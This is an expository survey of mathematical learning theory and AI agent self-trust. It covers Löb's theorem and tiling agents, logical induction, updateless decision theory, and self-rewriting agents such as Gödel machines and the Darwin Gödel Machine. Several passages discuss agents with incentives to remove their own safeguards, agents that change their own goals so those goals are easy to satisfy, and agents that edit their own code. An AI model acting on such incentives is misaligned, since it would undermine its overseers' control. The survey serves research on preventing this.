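He concludes that undecidable sentences are not learnable, and takes this to explain why people find them hard. But his result concerns only the deductive closure. A program can settle by trial and error whether PA leaves a given Π1 statement undecided. It outputs "undecided" until it finds a proof or a refutation, so it changes its answer at most once. Since all undecided Π1 statements are true, this also settles their truth.

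### Testing a hypothesis whose predictions nobody can compute

So far the learner has had only its own computations to go on. With observations, it can test a much larger range of claims, including some hypotheses whose predictions it cannot compute. Kelly and Schulte describe a hypothesis that specifies exactly what each observation will be. No program can compute these predictions, but there is a program that eventually rejects the hypothesis if and only if it is false.

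A simpler hypothesis also has this property. We number all programs that take no input, and suppose that each observation is a number. The hypothesis is that the i-th observation is 0 if program i never halts, and otherwise the number of steps that program i takes before it halts. No program can compute these predictions, because it would then solve the halting problem. But we can test them, and we will eventually detect any observation that doesn't match. If the i-th observation is 500, we run program i for 500 steps to check that it halts at exactly that step, as with the running times of total programs. If the observation is 0, we keep running program i, and reject the hypothesis if the program ever halts.

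The data must include the number of steps. If they contained only "halts" or "doesn't halt", we could never refute a false report that a program halts, because we would always have to allow the program more time.

Kelly and Schulte's own hypothesis covers all of arithmetic and builds on a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. In outline, the data list each sentence of arithmetic as true or false. If "there is an x such that A(x)" is listed as true, the data also give the smallest such x. If that number is 7, for example, the program checks that A(7) is listed as true and A(0) to A(6) as false. If the sentence is listed as false, the program rejects the hypothesis when it finds any A(n) listed as true. The program checks simple sentences such as 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation. Only the correct record of all arithmetical truths passes every test. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic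 defines the set of these truths, so they are far beyond the reach of trial and error.

The program may need later data to tell that earlier data were wrong, since the entry for A(7) may not have arrived yet. Kelly and Schulte prove that some such delay is unavoidable. If a program always rejected the hypothesis as soon as the data contradicted it, and did not keep rejecting it when it was true, we could compute the hypothesis's predictions by trying out possible data and seeing which did not make the program reject it.

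This creates a problem for Bayesian learners, who must give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte show that no Bayesian learner whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, whether or not they are computable, converges to the truth about this hypothesis on all possible data. But each such learner gives probability 1 to the set of data on which it does converge. This is a failure only if we require more than success with probability 1 by the learner's own probabilities.

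The hypothesis needs infinitely many possible values for each observation. If the data are bits, as in the earlier sections, and a program can refute a hypothesis that predicts a single sequence, we can compute that sequence. To find the n-th bit, we run the test on longer and longer strings until it has rejected all the strings with one of the two values in that position, and the bit is the other value. Kelly and Schulte leave open whether any hypothesis that interests scientists behaves like theirs.

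### Certainty about Π1 statements and its price

A learner could also give each sentence a probability that rises as the learner checks more cases. These probabilities are coherent if every theorem of PA has probability 1 and, whenever PA proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study the effect of adding a third rule, named after Haim Gaifman. It requires the probability of "for all x, A(x)" to be the limit of the probabilities of A(0), of A(0) and A(1) together, and so on. This seems a natural way to learn from examples. If a Π1 statement is true, PA proves each of these finite combinations, so they all have probability 1, and by Gaifman's rule so does the statement.

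But the rule then also fixes the probabilities of more complex statements. A true Σ2 statement follows from a true Π1 statement about its witness, so it also gets probability 1. A true Π2 statement is true in every instance, so it gets probability 1 by Gaifman's rule, and the same steps extend to every sentence of arithmetic. The only coherent probabilities that obey the rule are therefore 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines these probabilities, so no program can even approach them by trial and error.

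Without Gaifman's rule, a program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit. Mercier and colleagues start with PA and go through all sentences in order, adding each one unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete and consistent theory, whose sentences get probability 1 and all others 0. By mixing several such theories, they get probabilities between 0 and 1 that can change when the learner conditions on evidence. But if "PA is inconsistent" comes early in the list, the construction adds it, since PA can't refute it. Mercier and colleagues also object that we don't know at any finite stage how close the calculation is to the final value.

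A compromise is to require certainty in the limit only for true Π1 statements. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *New report*, MIRI's 2014 announcement of their paper, such certainty and some plausible coherence properties together imply that some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit.

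Three conditions on a computable process that keeps revising its probabilities are enough to prove a result of this kind:

1. The probability of every true Π1 statement tends to 1.
2. If the probability of φ tends to 1 and PA proves that φ implies ψ, then the probability of ψ tends to 1.
3. If the probability of φ tends to 1, the probability of its negation tends to 0.

We write a program e that uses its own code. On input x, it follows the process and halts when it finds a time after x at which the probability of "e is total" is below 2⁻ˣ. For input 10, the probability must be below 1/1024.

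Suppose e were not total. Then for some x, "e never halts on x" would be a true Π1 statement, so its probability would tend to 1. Since this statement implies that e is not total, the probability of "e is total" would tend to 0. But then e would find a low enough probability on every input and halt, which contradicts the assumption that e is not total. So e is total, yet for every x, the process's probability for this true Π2 statement falls below 2⁻ˣ at some time later than x. If this probability converges, it converges to 0.

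Our argument that e is total assumes the three conditions. PA can't prove that the process meets them. If it could, it would also prove that e is total, and by the second condition, the process would become certain that e is total.

Under these conditions, the probabilities of all sentences can't converge. Suppose they did. Let G be a sentence stating that there is a first time t after which G's own probability never differs from its value at t by more than 1/8, and that this value is at most 1/2. Since the probability of G converges, such a t exists. The statement that the probability stays within 1/8 of its value at t is then a true Π1 statement, so the process becomes certain of it. From this statement and a finite computation, PA can derive either G or its negation. If the value at t is at most 1/2, PA derives G, so the probability of G tends to 1, but it can't rise above 5/8. If the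 value is above 1/2, PA derives the negation, so the probability of G tends to 0, but it can't fall below 3/8.

A computable process can therefore have probabilities that converge to 1 for every true Π1 statement, or coherent probabilities that converge for every sentence, but not both. The limit that Mercier and colleagues construct is coherent, so it gives some true Π1 statement a probability below 1.

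### Misleading a learner with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski considers a Bayesian learner that starts with fixed computable probabilities and conditions on each theorem of PA that a teacher shows it. Demski shows that the teacher can push the learner's belief in an unsettled sentence as far up or down as the teacher likes, without ever telling the learner anything false. The simplest version of the result is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

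Such a learner can't start out coherent with respect to PA. If it gave every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, we could use it to write a program that answers "yes" or "no" on every sentence, with "yes" on all theorems and "no" on all refutable sentences. Let S be a sentence stating that this program answers "no" on S. If the program answers "no", PA can prove S by following the computation, so the program should have answered "yes". If it answers "yes", PA can likewise refute S, so it should have answered "no". The learner's probabilities therefore respect only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Garrabrant's argument also assumes that no theorem has probability 0. For simplicity, we assume that the probabilities are fractions that a program calculates exactly.

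Let φ be a sentence that the learner is unsure about. There must be a theorem ψ to which the learner assigns a probability of at most 50% given φ. Otherwise, given φ, it would assign every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, and a program could again separate the two. The teacher finds such a ψ and shows the learner "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is.

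Suppose that φ has probability 1/2 and that the learner gives ψ probability 1/2 if φ is true.

| Case | Before | After learning "φ implies ψ" |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ and not ψ | 1/4 | 0 |
| not φ | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The probability of φ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. The updated learner still meets the same conditions, so the teacher can find another theorem and halve the odds again. After ten steps, the odds are 1:1024 or lower. To raise the probability of φ, the teacher uses theorems of the form "not φ implies ψ". If the learner gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, the teacher can drive its belief in any undecided sentence up and down forever.

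The trick is to present ψ only as a consequence of φ, when ψ is true whether or not φ is. Demski compares this to someone who becomes more doubtful about the axiom of choice on learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the result that we can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original.

Demski argues that the problem matters even if beliefs about undecidable sentences don't, because the teacher can also mislead the learner about sentences that will eventually be proved or refuted, until it shows the proof. He is less worried about hostile teachers than about learners that mislead themselves by searching for proofs in an unfortunate order. A commenter suggests that a theorem-prover could follow each "φ implies ψ" with "not φ implies ψ", which would keep the probability within a certain range. But this makes the learner's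 beliefs depend on how the theorem-prover works.

Updating on "PA proves φ" instead of φ doesn't solve the problem. Demski proves a similar result for learners that do this, though for a somewhat different range of sentences. Another suggestion in the same discussion is that the learner should account for how the teacher chooses what to show. If someone shows us only the red balls from a pit, we shouldn't conclude that most of the balls are red.

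Sam Eisenstat found a learner that uses this kind of information and can't be misled in the same way. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes its construction. We choose a probability distribution that gives every sentence a positive chance, and draw sentences from it one at a time. We discard any sentence that contradicts the ones we have kept, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and draw again. The learner's initial probability for a sentence is the chance that the sentence appears somewhere in the infinite sequence we keep. A program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy.

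The learner treats the teacher's theorems as the beginning of this sequence. When the tenth theorem is ψ, the learner updates on "the tenth sentence is ψ", and not just on "ψ appears somewhere". As a result, the next sentence drawn could always be φ, however many consequences of φ the teacher has shown. If the chance of drawing φ is 1%, the probability of φ never falls below 1% unless the theorems shown so far contradict it. If the chance of drawing "not φ" is also 1%, the probability of φ never rises above 99% unless those theorems imply it.

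Eisenstat's learner also converges on every sentence, including those that the teacher never settles. For any undecided sentence φ, there is a finite set of sentences so large that the chance of drawing anything outside it is tiny compared with the chance of drawing φ. The draws will therefore almost certainly settle φ before they produce a sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so the teacher's theorems eventually stop ruling out any of these assignments. From then on, the probability of φ can hardly change. The limit depends only on which theorems the teacher eventually shows, not on their order. If these include every theorem of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent.

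However, the learner never becomes certain of anything that the theorems it sees don't imply. Suppose the chance of drawing "PA is inconsistent" is 1 in 1,000. If the teacher shows only theorems of PA, and PA is consistent, the learner's probability that PA is consistent never rises above 99.9%. The learner's model of the teacher is also wrong, because it expects to see every sentence or its negation eventually, but PA neither proves nor refutes many sentences. The simple guesser from the start of this section is right about PA's consistency from its first guess, but at every moment it also accepts false statements that PA refutes.

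## Can an agent trust its own future reasoning?

The learners discussed so far only had to predict or judge statements. An agent also acts, and often has to leave some actions to a later version of itself, which will have more data, more time or better software. If both versions rely on proofs in a theory T, the earlier one would like to argue that whatever the later one proves will be true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this argument.

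### Löb's theorem

Anyone who thinks T is sound will accept every statement of the form "if T proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, T proves such a statement only if it also proves A.

The proof uses two facts about any theory T that contains PA. First, whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves that statement, and this general fact is a theorem of T. Second, T proves that its theorems include everything that follows from them. Now suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".

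1. As with Gödel's sentence G, we can construct a sentence L for which T proves "L is true if and only if the following holds: if T proves L, then A".
2. By step 1, T proves: if T proves L, then T proves "if T proves L, then A".
3. T also proves: if T proves L, then T proves "T proves L".
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves: if T proves L, then T proves A.
5. By our assumption about A, T proves: if T proves L, then A.
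6. By step 1, the statement in step 5 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. T therefore proves "T proves L", and together with step 5 this gives A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that it does not prove 0 = 1. It would then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because an implication with a false first half is true. By Löb's theorem, T would prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

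Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence that states its own provability. T does not prove Gödel's sentence, which states its own unprovability, but Henkin's sentence seemed as if it could be either provable or unprovable. By construction, if T proves Henkin's sentence, then the sentence is true, so by Löb's theorem T proves it.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) interprets Löb's theorem as a result about trust. One proof system trusts another about a statement A if it proves "if the other system proves A, then A". Under this definition, a system can trust itself about A only if it can already prove A.

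### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequences for agents in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to create successors that choose the way it does, as one tile repeats across a floor. According to *Tiling Agents*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, a purely logical agent would need to prove that the conclusions of a successor with the same axioms will be true in order to trust it. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent can't prove this.

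Suppose a controller has to choose a setting for a valve on a water tank. We have a program that simulates the tank, so "with setting 7, the tank never overflows" is a Π1 statement, which we call Safe(7). The controller uses a setting only if it has proved in T that the setting is safe. It can also hand over to a faster controller that uses the same theory and rule, but it first needs a proof that the tank will not overflow afterwards.

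Suppose the successor will either leave the valve shut, which T proves to be safe, or use setting 7. The first controller can reason that if the successor uses setting 7, it will have found a proof of Safe(7) in T. To conclude that the tank is safe, the controller also needs the step "if T proves Safe(7), then Safe(7)". By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only if T proves Safe(7). The controller therefore has to prove that setting 7 is safe before it can approve the successor, even though finding that proof was the successor's job.

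The problem is worse if setting 7 makes the tank overflow after an hour. T proves that it does, since this takes only a finite simulation, and we can see that the successor will never use the setting if T is consistent. But the controller can't prove that the successor won't use it. To do so, it would have to prove that T does not prove the false statement Safe(7), which would imply that T is consistent.

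A consistent T proves no false Π1 statement, so for Π1 safety conditions the controller needs only the consistency of T as an extra axiom to approve the successor for all settings at once. For a Σ1 condition, such as "the pump will restart at some point", it would need the 1-consistency of T.

Limiting the successor's search removes the logical obstacle. If the successor considers only proofs of up to a million symbols, T can check all of them in advance to settle what the successor will find. The practical obstacle remains, because the controller must then do the successor's work.

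### Weaker successors and endless descents

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. The controller can use T with the added axiom "T is consistent" and approve a successor that uses T alone. If it adds ten such axioms, each stating that T plus the previous axioms is consistent, it can start a line of ten successors. Their theories follow the progression from an earlier section in reverse order.

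*Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. The same is true of PA, so a controller that uses PA can, without new axioms, approve a successor that uses IΣ₁₀, the part of PA that limits induction to Σ₁₀ formulas. That successor can then approve one that uses IΣ₉. But each generation can prove fewer settings safe than the one before, although successors were supposed to do better. The first controller must also decide how many generations there will be.

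The 2013 paper contains more elaborate constructions, among them a descending sequence that never ends. The following version is enough for Π1 safety conditions. Let C₀ be PA, and let each Cₘ₊₁ be PA with the added axiom "Cₘ is consistent". Let Dₙ be PA with the added axiom "if ZFC is inconsistent and k is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC, then the theory C with index k − n is consistent". Each Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, by considering two cases:

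- If ZFC is consistent, so is Dₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all of its axioms.
- If ZFC is inconsistent, then k is larger than n, which PA can check for any particular n. By the axiom of Dₙ, the theory C with index k − n is consistent. That theory proves the axiom of Dₙ₊₁, so Dₙ₊₁ is consistent too.

If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and each controller in an infinite line can approve the next. But no controller in the line can prove that this holds for the whole line. Suppose PA proved, for all n at once, that Dₙ proves the consistency of Dₙ₊₁. Then PA could also prove that if PA proves all the theories inconsistent, each theory both proves and refutes the consistency of the next, so all of them are inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that they are all inconsistent, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

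We also can't extend the trust in such a line of successors from Π1 statements to everything a successor proves. Suppose a different agent is in charge each day, and one of them has to press a button. Each agent waits if it finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. If today's agent trusts tomorrow's theory, it can prove that a later agent will press the button, because tomorrow's agent will either press it or have a proof that someone after it will. So today's agent waits. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

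This is the procrastination paradox. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a similar theorem, that if each theory in an infinite sequence proves the next is sound, none of them is sound. The paradox shows that an agent can also trust its successors too much, so the Löbian obstacle is more than a technical problem that a better axiom would remove.

In another construction, by Fallenstein, all agents use a single theory with a symbol κ for an unspecified number. Under its special axioms, if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is positive, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The theory's theorems hold whatever number κ stands for, by induction. The special axioms hold trivially for κ = 0, and if the theorems hold for one number, the axioms hold for the next.

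The controller now aims to show that the tank will not overflow in the next κ hours. It runs the tank safely for one hour, then hands over to a successor with the same theory and aim. The successor will act only on a proof that the next κ hours are safe, from which the controller may infer that κ − 1 of those hours are safe. Adding its own hour gives κ, so it can approve the successor. Since κ can be any number, we can conclude from outside the theory that the tank never overflows.

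The theory doesn't get weaker from one generation to the next, but the agent can't always reach the conclusion we do. It can conclude only that what its successor proves is true if κ is positive, and it can't prove that κ is positive. The method also depends on dividing the goal into stretches of time, so it suits a goal like "avoid an overflow" much better than one like "press the button on some day".

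In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask what such constructions should achieve. An agent that could foresee every decision of a smarter successor would be as smart as the successor, so a less capable agent has to rely on more abstract facts, such as that the successor acts only on proofs. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They argue that the usual model of an expected utility maximiser does not follow it, because the agent calculates the value of each option from its consequences, which here include everything the successor will do. The proof-based agents follow the principle, but they are simplified models, and nobody knows whether a real agent would reason about its successors in this way.

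### Probabilities that describe themselves

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly. In their setting, P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that contains a symbol for P itself. They require that if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, P is certain that it does:

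if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that some coherent P meets this condition for all sentences φ and all fractions a and b.

The condition avoids paradox because its inequalities are strict. Let G be a sentence stating that P(G) is less than 1/2. If P(G) were less than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If P(G) were greater than 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and does the same for any narrower interval around 1/2, but it assigns only probability 1/2 to the statement that P(G) is below 1/2.

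P must therefore violate Gaifman's rule from the previous section, which requires that if every instance of a general statement has probability 1, the statement itself does too. For each n, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is above 1/2 − 1/n. If P followed Gaifman's rule, it would also assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is at least 1/2, and it would then assign probability 0 to G.

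An agent faces two further problems. First, no program can compute such a P, because coherent probabilities are not computable (see the previous section). Second, the condition concerns only the probabilities P assigns now, but an agent that leaves a decision to its later self needs to know how far to rely on probabilities it has not yet worked out.

### The logical inductor's self-trust

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a computable process, called a logical inductor, that has this kind of trust in the limit. It revises its probabilities for sentences each day so that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it at limited risk. To refer to its later self, we use a function f that gives a later day f(n) for each day n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. A program must be able to compute f without taking too long.

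In the limit, the inductor's probability for φ on day n equals the probability it expects to assign to φ on day f(n). But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, points out that this can hold even if the inductor does not trust its later reasoning at all. Suppose the inductor thinks its later probability for φ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and believes it will be wrong either way. Its expected later probability is then 1/2. Its current probability is also 1/2, because it believes φ is true exactly when the later probability is 0.

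The self-trust theorem excludes this. Take a threshold p, such as 0.95, and a small margin δ, such as 0.01. Let W be a number that measures how clearly the later probability of φ exceeds p. It is 0 up to 0.95, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.96, and stays at 1 above that. Writing Eₙ for the value that the inductor expects on day n, and counting φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem states:

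Eₙ(φ × W) ≥ p × Eₙ(W) − εₙ, where the error εₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

If W could only be 0 or 1, the left side would be the probability that φ is true and the later self is confident of it, and Eₙ(W) would be the probability that the later self is confident. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of φ given that the later self is confident, which by the theorem is at least about 0.95. So if the inductor learned that its later self will be more than 95% sure of φ, it would become at least about 95% sure itself. For example, suppose the inductor now gives φ a probability of only 0.3 and expects W to be 0.2. It must then give a probability of at least about 0.19 to φ being true and its later self being confident of it.

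The gradual threshold is necessary because of sentences like G. Let φ say that φ's probability on day f(n) will be less than 0.5. If the inductor learns that this probability will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false, and *Logical Induction* says that it will assign φ a "very low" probability. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of roughly 0.5. A theorem with a sharp threshold would be false for this sentence. With a gradual threshold, the theorem implies that the inductor expects the later probability to exceed 0.5 by almost nothing, because whenever it does exceed 0.5, φ is false and contributes nothing to the left side.

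We can see why Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this by trying to repeat its proof with "the later self gives more than 95% to" in place of "T proves". If A is 0 = 1, the sentence L is the claim that its own later probability will not be above 95%. In Löb's proof, L is a theorem, T proves that it is a theorem, and A follows. The same argument fails for the inductor because a probability can settle at the threshold, whereas a sentence is either a theorem or not. If the inductor gave L clearly more than 95%, it could calculate that L is false, and if it gave clearly less, it could calculate that L is true. So the probability of L tends to 95%, the inductor can't tell which side of the threshold it is on, and 0 = 1 gains no support.

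An agent that acts on high probabilities can therefore approve, at least roughly, a later self that does the same. But this falls well short of a rule for safe action. The error εₙ vanishes only in the limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the particular day on which the agent has to decide. It also guarantees nothing if the condition becomes too improbable, since the error may then be larger than Eₙ(W). This is a problem for comparing actions, because the agent has to ask what would follow from actions it is almost certain not to take. The theorem also covers only the later probabilities of the same inductor, not those of a successor with a different design.

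### From trusted beliefs to trusted decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address the missing question of how the agent chooses. They say that one stage of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other stage when given the chance. They want designers to be able to show that an AI system has no incentive to remove its own safeguards, but present their results as sketches about idealised agents.

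Many ways of choosing fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, paying is the better plan, with an average gain of $45. But after heads, an agent that takes the result into account keeps its $10. An agent that foresees this would want to modify itself before the toss so that it pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict by choosing what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

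In one version of the theory, the agent picks a complete plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. A plan that includes self-modification is then worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The researchers find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes a single calculation and never has to rely on a later one, so nothing in the theorem corresponds to the Vingean principle.

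Another version of the agent chooses separately in each situation, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too and gets only $5. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such situations don't arise, and that a self-modification can determine only one other choice. With these and a few more assumptions, they prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either. The agent only needs to foresee that it will follow the same rule later, not what it will do.

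For the proof to work, the agent must assume that whatever its later calculation selects will be worth at least as much as the option that is actually best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The system of Christiano and his co-authors could supply these, but no program could run it.

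Demski and colleagues explain why logical induction, the natural replacement, isn't enough. An updateless agent asks what it would have committed to at the outset, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are worthless as a guide. The agent needs a way to use later calculations whenever this does no harm. Demski and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that the predictor tosses several times as a demonstration. If the predictor takes the same demonstration into account when it judges whether you would have paid, you should pay only if the probability of heads now seems lower than 10/11. If it averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the demonstration and pay.

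The other problem is that the agent has to weigh all the states of belief it might end up in, and a sentence listing all those states would be too long. On any given day, an inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, all of them far shorter than that list. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed additional rules for such long sentences, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs counts as learning an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and some further conditions would give a better theorem, but have not proved one.

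These results take the agent's goals as given. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by its future goals could make itself perfectly content by choosing goals that are easy to satisfy.

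### Rewriting on proof and rewriting on tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own program. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial program and environment, and the utility it should maximise. While the machine goes about its tasks, part of it searches for a new program and a proof that switching to that program now has a higher expected utility than continuing the search. It switches when, and only when, it finds both.

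*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates Schmidhuber's result that every such switch is globally optimal. Continuing the search leaves open every switch the machine might make later, so a proof that switching now is better than continuing also covers those later switches. But the switch is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the machine never makes a useful change whose benefit it can't prove. The Löbian obstacle suggests that some of these missed changes will be important. If the benefit of a new proof searcher depends on the rewrites it will later approve, the machine must establish that proofs in its own theory are reliable.

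The machine also can't escape the limits described in the earlier sections by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the current program and the proof searcher as parts of the changing state of one computation. A self-rewriting predictor that always answers is still a single total predictor, so Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it never learns.

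Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model, and changes only the program. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. This agent studies its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The result joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents stay available because a later improvement may start from one of them. The experiment ran for 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Gains levelled off early when the original agent made all the edits, and the system also did worse without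 the archive. The rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive were fixed.

Tests avoid the Löbian obstacle because the system doesn't have to establish anything about its successors' reasoning in advance, but they show only how those successors do on the tasks tried. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a follow-up system by Wang and colleagues, tries to look further ahead by choosing agents based on the results of all their descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the measure from a limited number of tests.

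In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare several of its own attempts, or its own attempt with that of an unrelated agent, before it edits its code. With the same model and the same number of tests, their system improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much wider on 60 Polyglot tasks, where their system rose from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. Liu and colleagues then tested the agents evolved on Polyglot on a harder version of SWE-bench. The starting agent scored 16.7% there, their evolved agent scored 26.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scored only 13.3%. So changes that improve an agent's results on one set of tests can make it worse at other tasks. Liu and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that an edit is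 correct or general.

In the original Darwin system, a fixed procedure told each agent what kind of improvement to attempt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure editable too. Gains on coding were similar to those of the original system. On predicting which research papers a conference had accepted, the score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing hand-built reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Improved procedures also helped in a new field, grading mathematics solutions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The tests stayed fixed in these experiments. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the reviewer that helps to judge the agents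 evolves along with them.

A statistical guarantee is weaker than proof but stronger than plain testing. If a system accepts each useless change with a probability of 5%, and the tests are independent, it will almost certainly have accepted at least one after a hundred such changes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the total error over all future tests. For example, the system could allow an error of 2.5% on the first test and 1.25% on the second, halving the allowance each time. The probability that it ever accepts a change that is not an improvement then stays below 5%, however long it runs. This guarantee requires every test to be valid given what happened before, and it covers improvement only on the chosen measure. Later changes need increasingly strong evidence, so the system will reject some that would have helped.
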